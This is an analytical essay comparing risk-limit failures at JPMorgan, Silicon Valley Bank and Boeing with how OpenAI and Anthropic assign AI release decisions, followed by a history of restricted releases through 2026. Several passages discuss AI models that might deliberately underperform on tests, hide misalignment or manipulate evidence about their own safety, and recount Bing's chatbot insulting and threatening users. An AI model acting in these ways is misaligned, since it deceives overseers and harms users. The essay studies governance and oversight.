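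In January, the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank above its limit of $125 million. The bank's leaders, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new model that cut the VaR of the same portfolio from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office well below its limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

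An analyst in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office developed the model. The bank's model reviewers approved it even though it relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. The bank's own investigators later found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model measured.

JPMorgan also calculated a more severe measure for its regulators, the one-year loss that the portfolio should have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. By late February, this had reached $6.3 billion. A senior risk officer in the Chief Investment Office thought the figures looked like "garbage", but the portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. If the measure had been accurate, the chance of a loss that large would have been only about 1 in 1,000, so either JPMorgan was extraordinarily unlucky or even this measure was too low.

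The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. JPMorgan had enough warnings, but its managers didn't treat them as a reason to stop. The bank could afford the mistake, since it still earned about $21 billion that year.

### Silicon Valley Bank's assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits grew rapidly during 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In its 2023 review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve found that SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to the breach by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank.

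Suppose a bank owns bonds worth 100 that would lose 6 if interest rates rose by one percentage point. Its low-interest deposits become more valuable when rates rise, because replacing them would cost more, and the gain is larger if the deposits stay longer. If the bank assumes they will stay two years, the gain might be 2 and the net loss 4. If it assumes five years, the gain might be 5 and the net loss 1. Measured risk falls by three-quarters, although the bank has the same bonds and depositors.

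SVB's managers also removed hedges, contracts that would have protected the bank against rising rates, because they expected rates to fall again. The Federal Reserve found that they had focused on short-run profits and on guarding against falling rates, which turned out to be the wrong risk. The Federal Reserve's own stress tests might not have revealed the mistake, because SVB wasn't due to take one until 2024 and the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that short-term rates would stay near zero.

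From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own stress test of whether it would have enough cash if depositors withdrew their money. Managers arranged to borrow more in an emergency, but they did so too slowly. They also made the test's assumptions less conservative. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

SVB's chief risk officer was formally independent of management. According to Fortune (2023), the officer reported to the board's risk committee, which had the power to hire, evaluate and dismiss the holder of the post. But according to the Federal Reserve OIG, the officer was removed in 2022 by management, which had concerns about the officer's experience and qualifications. The post was then vacant for about eight months.

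Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no chief risk officer for months, but that alone doesn't prove neglect. Clifford Rossi, a former Citigroup risk officer, told ThinkAdvisor for its 2023 article *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* that his own post had been open for eight months before he joined. He was also struck by the apparent lack of risk-management expertise on SVB's risk committee. The committee more than doubled its meetings in 2022, to 18, according to Banking Dive. Frequent meetings would raise a bank's score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but at SVB they were probably a response to trouble.

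SVB had bought most of its long-term bonds by the end of 2021, while it still had a chief risk officer, so the later vacancy can't explain the bank's largest exposure. A strong officer might have made more difference in the second half of 2022 by objecting to the easier stress test.

By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) planned to hold to maturity had lost $15.2 billion in market value, almost as much as the bank's capital of $15.5 billion. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The federal insurance fund's estimated loss was $16.1 billion.

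Supervisors had noticed many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's bank regulator wrote to SVB's board in May 2022 after reviewing its governance and risk management, and supervisors told the bank that its risk program was "not effective". But staff interviewed for the Federal Reserve's review described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before they acted. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they could deliver it.

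### Boeing's four seconds

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor set it off repeatedly. The pilots couldn't regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct an MCAS malfunction, and the response time assumed in federal guidelines was four seconds or less. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the condition as "catastrophic", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The article summarizes *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff.

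The reaction time mattered because aviation rules require more protection against failures that do more harm. A catastrophic failure must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing expected pilots to correct an MCAS malfunction, so it put the malfunction in less serious categories, which let the system rely on one sensor. If Boeing's engineers had assumed a reaction time of more than 10 seconds, they would have had a strong reason to redesign the system.

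Some Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's concern. On November 1, 2012, one wrote to another that "the reaction time was long", according to Fortune (2020). But the MAX's chief project engineer later told House investigators that he had approved a critical change to MCAS without knowing about the pilot's warning. Boeing also withheld the test data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency relied partly on Boeing employees authorized to do certification work on its behalf, and investigators found multiple cases in which these employees failed to alert it to possible safety problems.

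The concern also had no obvious way to reach the board. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors, partly because the shareholders alleged that no board committee had been directly responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

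An unfinished FAA review found that Boeing had complied with all certification requirements, but implied that both Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One slow reaction in a simulator was a good reason to test more pilots, even though it didn't establish how long most of them would take. The extra tests would have been a small expense compared with the losses from a crash.

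After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the plane's MCAS software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. This was expected-value reasoning, since most predicted crashes would have happened years later, after the fix. But the estimate covered decades of flying by thousands of planes, and the second crash came within five months of the first, when airlines had fewer than 400 of them. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it probably underestimated the risk.

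### Who chooses the assumption

At all three companies, people who benefited from a low estimate of risk controlled an important assumption behind it. JPMorgan's investment office developed its own value-at-risk model, SVB's managers chose the assumption about how long deposits would stay, and Boeing controlled the test results that cast doubt on its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

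A unit that chooses its own risk model can report too low a risk even if nobody lies. Suppose a unit's true risk is 100 and its analysts have three defensible models. Each model independently gives a figure of 70, 100 or 130 with equal probability, so each is right on average. If the unit always adopts the model with the lowest figure, it reports an average of 80. With a limit of 90, it appears to comply about 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it chose a model at random.

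An independent risk officer won't correct this bias if they see only the figure the unit chose. SVB's board had a similar problem. Management's updates didn't properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022, four months after the bank began failing its own tests.

A committee can reduce the bias by having someone outside the unit choose the model before anyone sees the results. It can also require a unit that wants a new model to run it alongside the old one for several months, report both figures, and keep the higher one within its limit until the trial ends. Under that rule, JPMorgan's investment office would have had to report $132 million as well as $66 million, and it would still have been over its limit.

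Taking the choice away from the unit has a drawback, because traders and engineers often understand their products better than the people who check them. A lower estimate may also be correct, and a committee that rejected every reduction would raise many false alarms. It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the lower figure. The same rule would suit AI companies' safety committees when the team building a model supplies the evidence about its risks.

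### Accidents, markets and attackers

Even an unbiased committee would have more trouble measuring the risk of an attack than the risks in these cases. A bank can check its VaR model against daily results. If the model is right, losses should exceed the 99% VaR on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and regulators presume that a model with ten or more such days is faulty. A company that faces one serious attack in a decade can't check its estimates this way. A year without an attack may mean that its defenses are good or that an attacker is waiting.

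Engineers can also guard against accidents with backup systems. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. But a saboteur who knew how to corrupt one sensor could probably corrupt the other on the same flight, so the second would provide much less protection against sabotage.

Market risk is somewhere between accidents and attacks, because other people react to what a company does. Some hedge funds traded against JPMorgan once they had worked out how large its positions were. SVB's depositors had more reason to withdraw their money when they saw others withdrawing, and a bank that had used earlier runs to estimate how fast deposits could leave would have been badly unprepared. In 2008, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days, less than half of what SVB's withdrew in one. But the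 hedge funds wanted to make money, and the depositors wanted to protect theirs. SVB might have stopped the run by showing depositors that it had enough cash, which wouldn't work on an attacker who wanted the bank to fail.

Stress tests are more useful than value at risk (VaR) for assessing attacks because they don't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. But an attacker can avoid the tested scenarios, so a committee should let its testers study the finished defenses and then invent new scenarios, instead of giving them a fixed list.

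## How AI companies assign the release decision

AI companies plan for attackers more thoroughly than most corporate risk committees do, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who decides. The companies wrote these rules and can amend them, but the rules are detailed enough to read like a statute, checking what each clause requires and leaves out.

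OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version on September 1. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2.

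### OpenAI's two reports and three findings

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

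Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores the company chose in advance as signs of danger. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review risk evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group also considers how reliable the tests are, so the scores alone don't determine its conclusion.

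A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about in the proposed release, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. The group then makes one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it recommends release.
- It wants further evaluation of the safeguards.
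- It finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends stronger ones or a different form of release.

Even the group's most negative finding comes with suggestions for how the release could go ahead, and the group is expected to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". CFIUS similarly looks for mitigation before it considers blocking a deal. Still, the group must be confident before it recommends a release, so at this stage the burden of proof falls on the people who want one.

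OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which team writes the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI could comply with the framework either way, because the group is entitled to a report but independent staff don't have to write it. The group may seek outside expert opinions but doesn't have to. The framework doesn't rule out an arrangement like the one at JPMorgan, where traders benefited from a risk model that their own office had built.

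### The chief executive's final say

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the last word when the members disagree. The chief executive can also decide without the group. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", so it can't delay a release that the chief executive wants. In export licensing, by contrast, a department that keeps losing can still delay a license for up to 37 days.

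The rule makes one identifiable person responsible. This is a better argument for it than the need to act without the group in an emergency, because the framework already provides a fast track for urgent risks. The rule's weakness is that the same person answers for the company's revenue, and the group's members depend on that person for reappointment.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. A release doesn't have to wait for the committee. That may be good enough for a model on OpenAI's own servers, but a reversal a week after the company published a model's weights would achieve very little. OpenAI's framework treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new review, but it doesn't require the board's approval beforehand.

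OpenAI's advisory group bases its judgment on a list of factors that covers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not the model's benefits. The chief executive has no such list and can weigh benefits without anyone recording how much they counted. The President has the same role in CFIUS cases, but presidential decisions are public. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, possibly with redactions, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. Outsiders have no right to request one and might never learn that the chief executive had overruled the group.

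Read strictly, the framework limits the chief executive, because OpenAI says it won't release a High model until the risk is sufficiently minimized. But the chief executive also decides whether a release meets that limit. Under the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI will also document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. This is useful because it gives the company a reason to reopen the decision later.

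### Anthropic's Risk Report

OpenAI's group reviews a particular release, whereas Anthropic assesses the company's whole position in a central Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. A new release doesn't require a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

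Anthropic's own experts draft the report. For each threat, they describe the evidence and safeguards and analyze the remaining risk. An overall assessment follows, and then a risk-benefit determination, in which the company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The benefits are supposed to be "to the world", so profit alone shouldn't count. The policy doesn't include a scale for measuring benefits or set a level of risk that no benefit could justify.

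Other employees criticize the draft, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve the release or development plans that depend on it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If both must consent, the officer has a veto that nobody on OpenAI's advisory group has, but if the chief executive has the final say, the officer only advises.

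After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Neither body ordinarily has to approve anything. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

The Trust can ask for an outside review of the report. Otherwise, one is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then, the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. The review could still embarrass Anthropic into changing course, and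 the company says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board sees the report. Earlier scrutiny has to come from employees. At least 200 must receive the final unredacted report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

If a marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release include a public acknowledgment but not a board vote.

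This is the strongest check in either company's rules, because the Trust doesn't profit from a release. But the policy doesn't make the board or the Trust responsible for deciding whether the argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one of the two people whose authority the check limits would probably decide whether they need permission.

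Suppose a model's benefits are worth 100 and its absolute expected harm is 120, or 30 after Anthropic subtracts the harm that rivals would cause anyway. The company can justify the release only by pointing to its rivals, so the board and the Trust have to approve it. If the estimate of absolute harm falls to 90, the benefits exceed it without that subtraction, and the board and the Trust no longer have to approve. A small revision to an uncertain estimate could thus remove the check, just as Silicon Valley Bank got back within its limit by changing an assumption about its depositors. An outside reviewer should most closely examine estimates of absolute harm that are slightly below the estimated benefits.

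| | OpenAI | Anthropic, ordinary case | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff write two reports, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews them | Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticize it | Same, with a comparison of competitors if industry-wide risk is high |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same two, but the board and the Trust must also approve |
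| Who can reverse | Board | Policy names nobody, though the board has general authority over the chief executive | Board or Trust can withhold approval |
| Whether benefits count | Not for the advisory group; no stated rule for the chief executive | Yes, explicitly | Yes, including the benefits of staying at the frontier |

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also requires a structured argument for the safety of models that reach its danger thresholds, but it leaves approval to a corporate governance body rather than a named executive. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same year, requires that executives receive a case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to the rule of maximizing expected value under a cap on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's written standard includes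 only the cap, while Anthropic's current one requires weighing benefits against risks but sets no fixed cap.

### How Anthropic's threshold became a weighing of benefits

Anthropic also began with a cap on risk. In September 2023, as Anthropic later summarized it, the company publicly promised not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If a model crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop. The decision didn't ordinarily depend on the model's benefits or on what rivals were doing.

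Anthropic kept this commitment for more than two years but came to rely more on judgment in the testing behind it. The first version called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety margin to allow for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that nobody could yet predict how large the margin should be. It also admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as sampling many answers and using the best. A competent attacker would have used those techniques, so the tests may have understated the danger, though Anthropic thought this unlikely.

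Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, changed the commitment by putting what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do in separate columns. Under the industry column, developers of AI that could automate top-tier research should show that using or stealing the model would not make even attackers backed by powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own column lists steps it can take by itself, such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and publishing what it finds. Anthropic could complete every item in its own column without meeting the industry safety standard.

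Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now sets goals for the company's own work. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly and not to weaken a goal merely because the company has missed it.

Anthropic still makes one firm promise to delay, which applies when it is ahead. If it has or will soon have a model above the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its promise to match its competitors' protections also requires it to delay if necessary, but only when all those competitors can make a strong safety case.

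Most realistic situations fall between these two cases. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the promise would more often than not fail to apply, even in a fairly careful industry. Uncertainty can also keep the promises from applying, since one requires "clear evidence" and the other "strong evidence". If Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are, it has no duty to wait, which shifts the burden of proof from those who want to go ahead to those who want to delay.

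### Whether the old limit was removed when it began to bind

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy is the collective-action argument that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Defenders of the change can add that the old promise was never as firm as it sounded. From 2024, a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Trust, as it still can. If the company would have abandoned an unconditional pause under pressure, it was more honest to say so beforehand than to let governments and rivals plan on one. Defenders can also argue that an ambitious but achievable goal motivates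 engineers, whereas a standard that one company can't meet alone mostly gives its staff a reason to argue that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

Critics argue that Anthropic removed the limit just as it began to constrain the company, and the dates partly support them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3 took effect two weeks later.

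That sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic must have been working on a complete rewrite for more than two weeks. The main new duty at that threshold was to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models. The company had already promised similar reports for its more capable models, and it published one the same day. Crossing the threshold would therefore have meant more paperwork and scrutiny, but not necessarily a pause. The requirements that might have forced a pause, above all security against powerful states, applied to future, more capable models.

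The smaller amendments are more troubling together. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first released a model under that standard. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This is a reasonable expected-value argument, but a security official would reply that a single insider working for a hostile government is the attacker to plan for.

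In July 2026, Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated research. A model now doesn't cross it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. The explanation makes sense, but the people who keep redefining the threshold would also have to act on it, and each time they know roughly where their newest models stand. Applying both the old and new definitions for a few reports, as a cautious bank would do with a new risk model, would show readers whether the revision changed the conclusion.

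OpenAI faces the same temptation. Its 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level, and the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. By Constantin's account, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and described the required safeguards, but still linked to the old framework. Setting a standard late doesn't necessarily mean lowering it, but a company that writes the standard after finishing a model will almost certainly know which wording would let the model pass.

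On balance, the collective-action argument justifies an exception to the duty to wait when careless rivals are close behind, but not when the company doesn't know where its rivals stand. Version 3 improved disclosure by requiring regular public reports on the total risk from all of Anthropic's models and an explanation of why the benefits justify it, which the old policy didn't require. Outsiders now have better information for criticizing a decision, but fewer commitments to cite if Anthropic goes ahead with weak safeguards.

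### Where worst-case testing gives way to average risk

Both companies use worst-case reasoning when they gather evidence and something closer to expected value when they decide. OpenAI's tests are meant to show everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. Even then, the company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better technique later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, when it couldn't rule this out.

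That caution is easy to defend when crossing a threshold only means adding safeguards. If the safeguards cost 10 and would prevent a loss of 5,000, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. Expected-value and worst-case reasoners would both add them in nearly every doubtful case. If crossing the threshold means a pause that costs 1,000 to prevent the same loss, the break-even chance rises to 20%, and the two will often disagree. This helps explain why companies accepted strict thresholds when models were weak and began to rewrite them as a pause became a real possibility. Even safeguards are starting to use more resources. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

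OpenAI first considers what an attacker could do with an unprotected model. The Safeguards Report then estimates how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Under the company's governance framework, that judgment takes account of the "scale and probability of harm". The staff who write the report make the first estimate, the advisory group decides whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the chief executive accepts or rejects that decision.

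A severe test at the start doesn't guarantee a cautious decision at the end. Suppose a release is worth 100. There is a 50% chance that a capable attacker will try to misuse the model, and testing shows that without safeguards the attacker would succeed 40% of the time and cause a loss of 10,000. If the safeguards fail against such an attacker with probability f, the expected loss is

0.5 × 0.4 × 10,000 × f = 2,000f

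The company should release the model if f is below 5%. At 2% the expected loss is 40, and at 10% it is 200. The capability test results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how well the safeguards withstand people who keep trying to get around them. OpenAI asks experts to attack its safeguards, but a failure rate measured before release covers only the attacks its testers thought of. The advisory group would learn more from a range for f than from a single estimate, and more still from knowing how quickly the company could patch a new attack.

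At Anthropic, the experts who draft the Risk Report make the change as they move from the evidence about what models can do to the analysis of what risk remains. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer adopt it when they approve the report. These two officials then compare the remaining risk with the benefits, which OpenAI's advisory group does not do.

The August 2026 report shows how much the conclusion can depend on a low probability. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If those phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance of a catastrophe that the safeguards fail to prevent is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. An expected-value reasoner compares that 0.8% with the benefits. A worst-case reasoner cares mostly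 about the 60%, because the company doesn't expect its safeguards to be reliable in the case where it would need them most.

The model itself may be the adaptive adversary in that case. Anthropic warns in its recommendations for the industry that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, and OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative estimate of a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms on tests. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The review could catch honest human mistakes, but Claude's approval is poor evidence against hidden misalignment, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve.

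A decision at release may come too late, since a misaligned model could do harm inside the company first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and OpenAI was still working on a framework for them. Such a rule would require someone to accept the remaining risk while the model was still changing, with less evidence about its abilities than the chief executive has at release.

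## Release decisions by AI companies

AI companies withheld models or released them in stages years before they wrote rules for doing so. Some of the most restrictive release decisions since then have gone beyond what the rules required, and the US government made or strongly influenced others in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the test in India

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but released only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It had no evidence that anyone was planning this, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the model's power and keeping outsiders from studying it.

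Because published weights cannot be withdrawn, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Two graduate students at Brown University had also already published their own full-size copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

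The concern that delayed GPT-2's release looks like a false alarm, though the delay seems to have done little harm. People later used language models for propaganda, but with much better models. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in early 2025, lists several reports from 2024 on deceptive uses of its technology, including covert influence campaigns. Seeing little misuse of GPT-2 over nine months was reasonable evidence about that model's risks, but very weak evidence about the risks of its successors.

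By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version of it and that the board had approved them only afterward.

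Microsoft tested its new Bing chatbot in India without approval, and nobody had to argue for the test because the people who might have objected weren't asked. Some users there complained that the chatbot was rude. Microsoft launched it widely in February 2023, and within days it was insulting and threatening users, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that an OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly because they felt he hadn't been candid with them, and he returned within days.

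The harm in India was minor, and the board might well have approved the test if Microsoft had asked. But a right of approval gives a board little control if a product team can start without it. CFIUS has staff who look for unreported deals, which is how it came to review HieFo's purchase of EMCORE's chip business. The joint board could have used a similar check, or a technical lock that kept a new model out of Bing until the board approved it.

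### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections meant for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had the capability.

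Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4 included a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and a good plan doesn't show that someone could acquire a weapon, so the trial couldn't prove that the model was dangerous. But the result was much too strong for anyone to call the model safe. Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with ordinary protections. Its executives instead put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, so they added filters that block dangerous biological requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

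OpenAI made the same choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability to be cautious. In testing, Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around the biological safeguards, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before the launch.

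The companies classified these two models as security officials wanted and still released them, as product teams wanted. Under OpenAI's earlier limit of "medium" risk, the same label could have blocked the release of ChatGPT agent. By July, the label only required adequate safeguards, which made it much easier to choose the cautious classification when in doubt.

Nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to either product, but the safeguards were less dependable than they seemed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still called the risk low. A cautious classification would have made no difference if an attacker had found the gap first.

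### A hacking model for defenders first

Anthropic's next major restriction cost it sales. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same ability to break into those systems, so Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access.

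Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this, so the company's executives went further than their own rules. They argued that defenders should have time to fix the worst flaws before attackers could find them.

On June 22, only about eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5-Cyber model for security companies and researchers. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the updated model rivaled Mythos. By then Anthropic had also sold a related model, Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards against hacking.

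Critics say that Glasswing found far more flaws than anyone could repair. According to Infosecurity Magazine, only 126 of Glasswing's more than 23,000 reported findings had led to entries in the public catalog of flaws. If defenders find 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 10 a week, maintainers will have fixed 110 after an eleven-week head start and will need another 89 weeks to fix the other 890.

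The case for restricting the model depended on what defenders would do with their head start, but there were too few people to check and repair flaws. The flaws existed before they were found, and maintainers could start with the most dangerous ones, but giving more defenders the model would have lengthened the queue of flaws to check and repair. Giving the maintainers money and engineers would probably have improved safety more per week of delay.

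### An order and a request from Washington

The US government reviewed, interrupted and delayed releases of frontier AI models in 2026, although its stated policy was that companies needed no permission. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials were to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

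Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't explain the security concern in detail.

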